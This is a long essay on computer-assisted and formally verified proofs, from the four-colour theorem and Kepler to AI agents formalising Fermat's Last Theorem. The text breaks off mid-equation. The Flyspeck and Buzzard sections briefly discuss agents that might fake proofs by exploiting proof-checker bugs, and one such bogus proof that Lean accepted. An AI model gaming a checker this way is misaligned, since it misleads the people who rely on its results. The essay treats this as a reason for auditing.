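Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and took one with as few countries as possible. He treated each country as a vertex, joined to the countries it borders, and removed a vertex v with at most five neighbours. The remaining graph is smaller, so four colours are enough for it, and Kempe had to show that v could be put back without needing a fifth. If v has at most three neighbours, a colour is free for it. If it has four, the difficult case is when they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that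 order around v. The red neighbour and all the vertices that can be reached from it through red and green vertices alone form a Kempe chain.

If the chain doesn't contain the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour green, so v can be red. If the chain does contain the green neighbour, part of it forms a closed loop with v that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue and yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour can't cross the loop to reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping the colours in that chain lets v be blue. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, so the smallest counterexample has no vertex of degree four.

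For a vertex with five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each is safe by itself, but the first can recolour vertices in the chain that was supposed to contain the second. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890 and used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are enough. Peter Guthrie Tait had published another proof in 1880, and a gap in it also went unnoticed for eleven years, although people could read both proofs from beginning to end.

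### Unavoidable sets and discharging

Since Kempe's method fails for a single vertex of degree five, later mathematicians looked at larger pieces. A configuration is a small cluster of vertices with specified degrees. It is reducible if a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. A vertex of degree four is one example. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulated map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them but cannot contain any.

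In 1904 Paul Wernicke found a new unavoidable set. He proved that if no vertex has degree below five, then some vertex of degree five has a neighbour of degree five or six. The argument is easiest to follow using a method now called discharging. Each vertex starts with a charge of 6 minus its degree, so the total is 12. If Wernicke's claim were false, every neighbour of a degree-five vertex would have degree seven or more. Each degree-five vertex, which has charge 1, now gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours.

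The degree-five vertices now have charge 0, and so do those of degree six, which neither gave nor received charge. A vertex of degree seven started at −1 and needs six neighbours of degree five to become positive. But its seven neighbours form a ring, so if six of them had degree five, two of those would be adjacent, which the assumption rules out. A vertex of degree eight started at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree end up even lower. No vertex has positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

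George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a diamond of four degree-five vertices is reducible. The ring of six vertices around it has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after colour swaps like Kempe's. The number of colourings roughly triples with each vertex added to the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of fourteen.

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from the 1930s, developed discharging into a general method and argued that a suitable unavoidable set existed. He expected it to have about ten thousand members. In the 1960s his collaborator Karl Dürre programmed a computer to test configurations. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed Dürre's test. Rumours of a proof spread, but the configuration failed after a 26-hour computer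 run.

### What Appel and Haken did

Haken thought the others were misdirecting their effort by collecting reducible configurations and hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. He and Appel instead used some of Heesch's rules of thumb to look for an unavoidable set whose members were likely to be reducible, and left most of the testing until later.

From 1972 Appel and Haken developed their discharging procedure by repeatedly running a program and correcting it. They recall that by 1975 the program was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies "often much cleverer than those we would have tried". But at the end of that year the procedure needed such large changes that they abandoned the program and did the discharging by hand. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes the computer's part as verifying a list of configurations that people had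 already identified. That is true of the finished proof, but it leaves out how much they had learned from the computer.

They finished in June 1976, having analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine, using 1,200 hours on three computers. The published proof has 487 discharging rules and 1,482 reducible configurations (other accounts give 1,476). They estimated that a person working full-time would need five years to check the computer's work on one of the harder configurations by hand.

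Their families helped check the part done by hand. According to Wilson, Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly misprints. She corrected all but fifty herself, and correcting the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because a bad configuration was always easy to replace. The journal's referees then worked through the discharging from the full notes and tested the reducibility calculations with an independent program.

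When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that August, he got polite applause, but many mathematicians in the audience were uneasy about its use of a computer. The part done by hand, called discharging, proved harder to check. Appel and Haken had said that a person could check it in a couple of months. Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the most thorough attempt he knew of was a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40 per cent of the discharging in a year. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to repair.

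### Newer proofs

Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour tried to verify the proof in the 1990s, but gave up after a week and spent a year writing their own. It appeared in 1997 and uses the same approach, with 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. They also had a computer check that the set is unavoidable, because they trusted it more than a person to handle such a long list of cases. This part runs to about 13,000 lines. A person can check any one of them, but Thomas admits that he and his colleagues lacked the determination to check them all. Others wrote independent programs for both parts of the proof, which confirmed the results.

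Running a program again is weak evidence, however, because it repeats any mistake the programmer made. Gonthier gives this as the reason for his project in *Formal Proof*. In 2000 he used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. But he might have misstated what the code was supposed to do, and the only way to settle that was to formalise the entire theorem, which he finished in 2005. A single configuration with a ring of fourteen can involve 20 million cases, far too many to write out as formal steps, so he wrote the testing procedure inside Coq and proved that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq could then run the procedure, and the result of each run counted as a proof.

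Formalising the proof also led Gonthier to what he believed was a new definition of a planar map. A Coq proof can't rely on a picture to show which vertices are inside a loop, so he had to express this without geometry. Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, remarks that formalisation very often makes the original proof clearer to people. In this case it clarified what it means for a map to be flat, but it did not explain why four colours are enough.

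The latest proof, in a paper dated 5 October 2026, depends on computers even more. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, prove that every triangulated map contains a number of places where a reduction is possible that is proportional to its size, rather than just one. This lets a computer find a four-colouring much faster than before. The proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, which no person needs to look at, and its programs handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by grouping them. It has not been formalised, partly because the calculation is much larger than Gonthier's. Readers are supposed to understand the algorithms and rely on a machine only to run them.

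Inoue and colleagues write that every correct proof of the theorem so far has used a computer. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) describes an attempt to find a computer-free proof using ideas from physics, but this approach has only recovered Birkhoff's result about the diamond.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem meant extending the concept of proof to include empirical evidence. In his view, an argument had to be surveyable to count as a proof, meaning that mathematicians could go through it and see for themselves that it held. Nobody could do this with the reducibility calculations. People believed the results because they had evidence that the computer and its program worked properly, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

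Other philosophers answered that, by this reasoning, mathematics had long been partly empirical. Someone who checks a long proof by hand relies on her memory and attention, and usually on other people's checking as well. This applies to most of the classification of finite simple groups. Dividing a calculation among many readers, as some suggested, would not give any one of them a view of the whole. Another reply keeps the traditional concept of proof but holds that an argument can be a proof even if people cannot survey it. On this view, Appel and Haken's argument would be an ordinary proof that is too long for us to survey.

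Ted Swart, who had been working on his own proof, pointed out that computers, unlike people, do not get tired. Thomas accepted that he had to trust the compiler and the hardware, but he thought it far less likely that they would produce the same wrong answer on every system than that a person would make a mistake checking the same number of cases. The theorem's history supports him. Kempe's proof was surveyable and still wrong, and the only serious mistake known in the 1976 proof was in the part done by hand. Gonthier's worry about programmers' mistakes is more serious than the worry about hardware, but his own formal proof largely answers it.

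Tymoczko's argument has not held up well as an argument about certainty. Reading a proof and running a program are both fallible, and the program is usually safer for this kind of work. But mathematicians also came to understand a proof by surveying it, and better checking cannot make up for losing that. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof gave no reason why the theorem is true, and that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proof relies on an unavoidable set of reducible configurations, and nobody can explain why such a set should exist.

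Even the 32 rules of the 1997 proof are only partly intelligible. The first few have a geometric meaning, but the group found the others by trial and error. Still, a student can learn how the proof works in an afternoon, and its method, discharging, has proved useful on other problems. *A Proof of Nash-Williams' Conjecture* (2026) uses it on a problem about dividing dense networks into triangles. Mathematicians therefore fully share the ideas of the four-colour proof, though its calculations are only checked.

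### Colouring Pythagorean triples

Another proof consists almost entirely of calculation. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

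The first half is easy to check, since anyone can take their colouring and test every triple in about a second. For the second half, they had to rule out every colouring. They turned the question into a formula with a variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple adds two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 these are

> (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

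so at least one of the three numbers is red and at least one is blue. The program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long, and a person can check it. A suitable colouring exists exactly if some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions at once. Programs that look for such a choice are called SAT solvers, after "satisfiability".

The formula can be made smaller. If a number occurs in only one triple, that triple can be dropped, because one can colour the number last and choose the colour so that the triple isn't all red or all blue. Repeating this leaves 3,745 variables. Red and blue are also interchangeable, so one may assume that 2,520 is red. The number of possible colourings still has more than 1,100 digits, so checking them one at a time is hopeless.

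Heule and colleagues instead divided the problem into a million cases, which they call cubes. Each cube fixes the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and the solver works out what follows. For instance, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, which may force the colours of other numbers. When a triple ends up all one colour, the solver adds a condition that rules out the combination responsible and tries again, until it has ruled out every colouring in the cube. A separate proof shows that the million cubes cover all the possibilities.

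The way the problem is divided into cases greatly affects the computing time. With the standard method for choosing which numbers to split on, the work would have taken an estimated 300,000 processor hours. After the researchers tuned the method by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 processors. The proof is the solvers' record of every condition they added, and it fills almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced this only to 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate that describes the division into cases. With it, anyone can regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

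*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports something close to this, done within months. The proof was reconstructed and converted into a more detailed format that took up 389 terabytes. A formally verified checker then confirmed all million cases in 2,608 days of processor time, a more thorough check than all but a few theorems with ordinary proofs have had. The only thing left to trust is that the formula expresses the question correctly, which depends on the 19-line program.

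### Is there a concept to share?

Heule and colleagues do offer a short explanation of why 7,825 is where the colouring fails. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are both red, and 625 and 7,800 are both blue. But

> 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first equation means that 7,825 can't be red, and the second that it can't be blue. Anyone can follow this and explain it to somebody else, but it doesn't explain why those four numbers must have those colours. For that, one has to go back to the search.

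A reader can learn very little from the search itself. Each condition a solver adds is a small lemma that later steps depend on, but Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The ideas a person can take away, such as how to split a hard problem into easy pieces, are the researchers' own. These ideas are useful for other searches, but they are about searching and would be the same if the colouring had failed at a different number.

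A concept that nobody has found may still explain the theorem. Heule and colleagues ask whether it has a human-readable proof or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best there is. They also conjecture that the colouring fails at some point for any number of colours, not just two. They add that this could be true for every number of colours but that each case might have only a proof like theirs, with the length growing so fast that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove the general statement.

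## The Kepler conjecture and machine-checked proof

Appel and Haken's calculations were a separate part of their proof, and a referee could repeat them with another program. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture that was much harder to referee, because its long mathematical text relied on three large pieces of computer code at many points. The referees never fully certified it. Hales then set out to check the whole argument with proof assistants, and he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

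### The conjecture

Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, in a booklet about snowflakes:

No packing of equal spheres is denser than π/√18, or about 74 per cent.

The density is the share of space that the spheres fill. A greengrocer's pyramid of oranges reaches 74 per cent. To calculate this, take a cube with the centre of a sphere at each corner and in the middle of each face, and let the spheres have radius 1. They touch along the diagonals of the faces, so each diagonal has length 4 and each side has length 2√2. The cube contains an eighth of each of the eight corner spheres and half of each of the six others, which makes four spheres. Each has volume 4π/3, and the cube has volume 16√2, so the density is

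> (16π/3) / (16√2) = π/√18 ≈ 0.7405.

The conjecture is hard to prove because some clusters are denser than the pyramid. A sphere surrounded by twelve others at the corners of an icosahedron is packed more tightly than a sphere in the pyramid, but copies of this cluster don't fit together without leaving gaps between them. A proof has to show that in every packing, however irregular, such gaps lower the overall density at least as much as the dense clusters raise it.

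### How the proof works

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, outline a revised version of the argument that follows the same plan as the original and is easier to state. It replaces the infinite packing with a question about one sphere and its neighbours. If a neighbour's centre is at a distance t from the centre of the sphere, and t is at most 2.52, the neighbour scores

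> (2.52 − t) / 0.52.

A neighbour that touches the sphere has t = 2 and scores 1. One at 2.26 scores a half, and one at 2.52 scores nothing. The claim is that the total is never more than 12. In the pyramid every sphere touches twelve others and the next nearest are 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12. The claim also implies that no sphere can touch thirteen others of the same size, which is difficult to prove in itself. To prove the claim, it is enough to consider at most 15 neighbours. A separate argument, which divides space into cells, shows that the conjecture follows from this claim and a large number of inequalities.

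Suppose some cluster scores more than 12. Its neighbours form the vertices of a graph that can be drawn on a sphere without any edges crossing. Hales proved that this graph must be "tame", which means, among other things, that each face has three to six sides. There are finitely many tame graphs, and a computer can list them. The original list had over 5,000, and the revised one has 18,762.

The computer then has to rule out each graph. The distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy a system of inequalities, and the aim is to show that no numbers do. The inequalities are mostly nonlinear, which makes them hard to handle, so the proof replaces them with weaker linear ones. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with the conditions

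> x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2.

If x is at least 2, we can replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y is at least 6, so it can't be at most 3. Computers are very good at solving problems of this type, called linear programs. For about half of the graphs, the linear version loses too much information, so the program has to split the problem into smaller cases. This leads to 43,078 linear programs in all.

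The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, with up to six variables each. The computer proves them using interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers, because testing individual values could miss one where an inequality fails. For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2, one can subtract the range of arctan x from the range of x. The result lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't prove the inequality because the range includes negative numbers. A better estimate, using the function's derivatives, gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, which does prove it. If the better estimate also fails for an inequality, the computer divides the range of the variables into smaller pieces and tries each one.

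### What the referees could check

Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, and a panel of referees spent years reviewing it. Hales and colleagues quote Jeffrey Lagarias, who writes in his account of the review that the nature of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found every one essentially correct. They became strongly convinced that the approach was right and that it reduced the conjecture to calculations of a manageable size, but they could not check everything. The *Annals* published a 121-page paper in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, still without complete certification.

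Checking a sample is a good way to find out whether an author is careful, but a less reliable way to find a single wrong step. The original proof of what Hales calls the main estimate, the most technical part of the text, contained an error that he and five colleagues corrected in a later paper. The referees' overall judgement was still sound, because the error could be repaired and the theorem is true.

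### Flyspeck

In January 2003, before either version was in print, Hales announced a project to formalise the proof. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) described it as the most complex formal proof anyone had attempted. At that stage the group was using three proof assistants and hoped eventually to have everything in one. They ended up with two. Isabelle checked the list of graphs, and HOL Light checked the rest:

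| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Computer time |
|---|---|---|
| Text, up to the main statement | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of 18,762 tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities took so long because the group didn't trust the computer's built-in arithmetic, which rounds its results. Instead, HOL Light proved the result of every addition and multiplication as a separate theorem. The group ran the checks on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. That October they repeated them on other machines at Radboud University and got identical results.

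The human labour is harder to add up. The official paper has 22 authors, and five people wrote doctoral theses directly related to the project. Much of the work was rewriting the proof so that it could be formalised. Hales wrote a new book-length version alongside the formal one and revised it as problems appeared. He kept the number of major concepts small, because each new one needed its own library of lemmas. He also broke long proofs into short, independent pieces that people could work on separately. In 1998 he had used the computer only after doing as much as he could by hand, but now he gave it whatever it could do. The new book was still not detailed enough, so the group added an 84-page appendix.

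Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors during the formalisation. One was a bug in the program that had listed the graphs in 1998. By luck, the original calculation never ran the faulty code, so the old list was right, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new version. They say they have not verified the original proof or its code, because they formalised the new proof instead.

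### What one still has to trust

Hales and colleagues write that a proof assistant "largely cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". Somebody still has to read the final statement. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture says that for every packing of spheres of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

> πr³/√18 + cr²

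of their centres. The container has r³ times the volume of one sphere, so the first term is the number of spheres one would expect at a density of π/√18. The second allows for the edge of the container, and matters less and less as r grows. A mathematician can see in a few minutes that this is what Kepler meant.

The group thought the weakest point was the link between the two proof assistants. The result about graphs was proved in Isabelle, translated by hand, and taken as an assumption in HOL Light. A mistake in the translation could mean that the statement assumed in HOL Light was not the one proved in Isabelle. The group also used a modified version of HOL Light to collect inequalities proved in separate sessions, and an auditor would have to inspect the modification. Mark Adams, a member of the group, argued that the auditor must allow for malicious intent as well as innocent mistakes.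 This may seem excessive for a team of mathematicians with a reputation to lose, but it is a more natural assumption about software agents that a company has told to finish a proof.

### Formalisation gets cheaper

In August 2025, Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof by hand takes days or weeks, even when the library already has all the concepts. The next month, the company Math, Inc. announced that its AI program had taken three weeks to finish formalising the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had worked on the formalisation for 18 months.

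*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, describes how quickly formalisation advanced after that. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the company's model Sol to formalise an AI-generated counterexample that answered a question of Paul Erdős. The argument depended on global class field theory, a large body of number theory from the early twentieth century. Only a year earlier, Buzzard had considered formalising this theory a fantasy. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

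### Fermat's Last Theorem

Since 2024 Buzzard had led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running on one of its Claude models had formalised the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles showed that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a very simple kind, but no such form exists. Each step relies on a large literature, most of which nobody had formalised.

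The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible, though one of the group's members also works for Anthropic. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the morning of the fifth day the agents' plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and that evening they finished the case they needed. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the agents did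 adapt 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human one.

The run produced about six billion tokens (the fragments of text a model writes). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable model. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic doesn't pay its own list price and the figure covers only output. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant of £1 million, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

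Comparing lines of code makes the agents look more productive than they were. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, more than a thousand times as fast as the contributors to Mathlib, but about 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate. According to The Next Web, Buzzard found that the code takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has fewer than six times as many lines.

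### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard compiled the proof himself and looked for signs of cheating, because an agent that found a bug in Lean could in principle use it to prove anything. He asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof, then inspected the hundred or so lines it returned and found them harmless. He considers a hack extremely unlikely, because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the theorem needs.

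He was right to look, because five days later Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof of the same theorem, a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 had accepted. The security firm had found a bug in every stable version up to that one, which Lean's developers have since patched. Anthropic's proof does not rest on Lean's own check alone, since two external checkers also accepted it. One of them confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

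Xena's *FLT* (2026) congratulates Anthropic on completing a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, which had been a benchmark for 20 years. But Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, because he was already 99.9 per cent sure of Wiles's proof and most number theorists were completely sure. He was impressed that agents could now formalise thousands of pages of research and build on their own earlier work. He expects the same methods to expose errors in the literature and make refereeing easier.

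He also still has work to do. In a passage quoted in a forum thread started by jlebar (2026), he explains that he had promised his funders to reduce the theorem only to results known in the 1980s, so Anthropic went much further than he had planned. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic formalised an older proof, and he doubts that it will write such a document. Its code can't go into Mathlib, because reviewers there are reluctant to read AI-generated code, most of which is poor, and they already have more than 600 contributions waiting for review.

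Most other people took the news calmly. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked a few days later that the formalisation had "hardly caused a stir". That reaction seems about right for a theorem that everyone already believed.

### The Stacks Project

The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and many people have contributed since. It is named after stacks, geometric objects whose points can have symmetries of their own. In January 2024, Buzzard mentioned in a discussion in the Lean community archive (2024) that two doctoral students had just formalised the definition of a stack as a computing project.

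In November 2026 Axiom announced that its agents had formalised the whole work. Mehta puts its length at roughly 7,654 pages, which became about 16 million lines of Lean. The company gave the agents only a loose structure and let them find their own tasks. Because nearly every result relies on earlier ones, the agents had to keep the definitions consistent across thousands of pages, and Axiom had not been sure they could.

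So far this is the company's claim. If it is correct, the formal version of the Stacks Project may be more useful than the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because algebraic geometers cite the project constantly and could formally check new work without first building the foundations. This depends on whether other people can work with the definitions, which is harder to test than whether the proofs compile. The formal version will also need upkeep, because de Jong's project is still growing. Martineau (2022), in *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point*, explains that de Jong never meant it to be finished.

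### Translating what people already understand

In all three cases the formalisers started from an argument that people already understood, so they did not need a computer to supply a missing idea. Hales knew what each part of his proof was for. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor wrote their account to explain Wiles's ideas, and the Stacks Project was written so that others could learn its subject. Machine checking made the results more certain, especially the Kepler conjecture, where the referees had been unable to finish.

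People who formalise a proof do not need to understand all of it. De Moura writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the team that formalised a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". But Scholze understood it and could answer their questions. Formalising IUT is harder because readers disagree about whether one of its central steps follows.

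An argument can also be formalised before anyone has understood it. In July 2026 a colleague told Buzzard that Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In a group of order n, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same is true of group schemes, a geometric version of groups, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it is false. Buzzard, who had once spent a week working on the question, refused to read the 12-page write-up because an AI system had written it, and asked for a formal proof. Another model produced a 1,076-line proof in four hours. Buzzard confirmed in less than five minutes that it used only Mathlib's definitions, stated the right theorem and compiled, so he knew the answer without having followed the argument.

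## Difficult proofs that readers did master: de Branges, Perelman and Scholze

Buzzard settled for knowing that Sol's answer was right. In three well-known cases, however, readers learned a hard argument that at first few people besides its author could explain. Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture won general acceptance within about six months in 1984. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture took nearly four years to be accepted. Peter Scholze asked for help with a theorem he wasn't sure he had proved, and a group using Lean finished checking it a year and a half later.

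### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

In 1916 the German mathematician Ludwig Bieberbach studied functions of a complex number z of the form

> f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

on the unit disc, the set of numbers at a distance of less than 1 from zero. He considered only one-to-one functions, which never send two points of the disc to the same place. This condition limits the coefficients. Take f(z) = z + az², and suppose it sends two different points z and w to the same place. Subtracting f(w) from f(z) and dividing by z − w gives

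> 1 + a(z + w) = 0.

Inside the disc, z + w can be any number of absolute value less than 2, so two points collide as soon as a exceeds ½ in absolute value. With further terms to compensate, the coefficient of z² can be as large as 2, and Bieberbach proved that it can't be larger. In a footnote, which Zorn (1986), in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*, reproduces, he guessed the general rule:

The nth coefficient of such a function is never larger than n in absolute value.

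The Koebe function, z + 2z² + 3z³ + …, reaches the limit for every n. It maps the disc onto the whole plane except for one ray, so its image could not get any bigger without overlapping itself.

By 1972 mathematicians had proved the rule for the coefficients up to the sixth, and nobody got further for twelve years. Koepf (2007) recalls in *Bieberbach's conjecture, the de Branges and Weinstein functions and the Askey-Gasper inequality* that some experts were trying to disprove the rule.

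De Branges, a professor at Purdue University, finished his proof at the end of February 1984, as part of a long manuscript about his own theory. He was hard to believe because in 1964 he had announced a theorem about Hilbert spaces that he could not substantiate. He told Karl Sabbagh that his colleagues never forgave him (*The strange case of Louis de Branges*, London Review of Books). Other people had published false proofs of the conjecture, and according to Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984), most people expected this one to contain some subtle error too.

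De Branges had in fact proved something stronger, which Isaak Milin of Leningrad had conjectured in 1971. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the coefficients of the logarithm of f(z)/z. Milin's conjecture is that for every n

> n(|c₁|² − 4) + (n − 1)(2|c₂|² − 4/2) + … + (n|cₙ|² − 4/n) ≤ 0.

For the Koebe function the mth coefficient is 2/m, so every bracket is zero. Milin had shown that his conjecture implies Bieberbach's, but Grinshpan (1999), in *The Bieberbach Conjecture and Milin's Functionals*, writes that few people seriously believed in this approach. De Branges used a method that Charles Loewner had invented in 1923 for the third coefficient. In this method a function changes gradually over time and ends up as a multiple of the Koebe function, where the sum is zero. De Branges replaced the fixed weights n, n − 1 and so on with weights that also change over time, and chose them so that the sum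 never decreases. Since the sum ends at zero, it can't have started above zero.

To show that the sum never decreases, he had to show that certain polynomials are never negative. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested this on Purdue's computer, and the results were enough to confirm the conjecture for the first thirty coefficients. Gautschi then phoned Richard Askey, an expert on such polynomials, and learned that Askey and George Gasper had proved the general inequality in 1976 for unrelated reasons.

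### The Leningrad seminar

De Branges was lucky in his first readers. He was already due to spend April to June in Leningrad under an exchange agreement between the American and Soviet academies, and Milin belonged to a seminar there on this kind of function. Evgenii Emelyanov spent three weeks presenting an earlier de Branges paper to prepare the other members. They then went through the proof in five sessions that lasted late into the evening.

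According to de Branges (1985), in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, Emelyanov was the first to confirm the argument and found a version that did not need the functional analysis behind it. Milin and Arcadii Grinshpan accepted the proof in Emelyanov's form. By the middle of May the seminar was convinced, and in June de Branges and the seminar's leader, G. V. Kuzmina, turned the members' written reports into a 21-page preprint. Nikolai Nikolski, who helped, later spoke of people who were ready to spend half a year on it. He may have been counting the writing and a second seminar's work on the background theory.

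That summer Carl FitzGerald and Christian Pommerenke simplified the argument again and circulated their version widely. De Branges thought their version was instrumental in getting the proof accepted. His own 16-page paper appeared in February 1985. Over the next dozen years analysts from several countries simplified every part of the proof, and Grinshpan's 1999 article proves the whole theorem in about ten pages for readers who know some complex analysis. All these versions keep de Branges's main idea. When Grinshpan wrote, nobody had found an essentially different proof.

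De Branges had mixed feelings about this success. In a grant abstract on Grantome, he complains that the visit to Leningrad separated the proof from its original context and conveyed only "a dim perception" of it, too little to guide further research. The two seminars had recommended a separate publication partly because they thought it would encourage people to read about the full theory. But it also let people learn the proof without the theory, which most analysts had no other reason to study.

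### The same author and the Riemann hypothesis

In April 2004 de Branges posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. This time nobody could separate the argument from his theory, and he warned that readers would need a broad knowledge of that theory. Sabbagh found no competent judge who had read all 121 pages. Nikolski, who was fond of de Branges, said he could organise another team in St Petersburg if someone provided a very large grant.

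Part of the reluctance was personal. De Branges described his relations with colleagues as disastrous, and he had already claimed, or come close to claiming, a proof of the hypothesis. The number theorist Atle Selberg joked that de Branges had made all kinds of mistakes, and that with the Bieberbach conjecture "he has made the mistake of being right".

Specialists, who have never accepted the proof, also had a good mathematical reason not to spend half a year on it. In 2000 Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had shown that a condition from which de Branges had hoped to derive the hypothesis fails for the relevant function. Conrey told Sabbagh that the theory was beautiful but wrong for this problem. Sabbagh feared that mathematicians might be ignoring a great discovery because they disliked de Branges. A reader replied in the magazine that de Branges had received six grants from the National Science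 Foundation for his work on the hypothesis.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

Henri Poincaré raised his question in 1904. Any loop of string on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. The conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge:

If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere.

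A three-dimensional sphere is the set of points in four-dimensional space at a fixed distance from a centre, and a stretched or dented version still counts as one.

In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed letting the shape of a space change by itself. His equation, the Ricci flow, is

> ∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g),

where g describes distances in the space and Ric(g) is a measure of its curvature. Where this curvature is positive, distances shrink. For a perfectly round three-dimensional sphere that starts with radius r₀, the equation reduces to

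> r² = r₀² − 4t,

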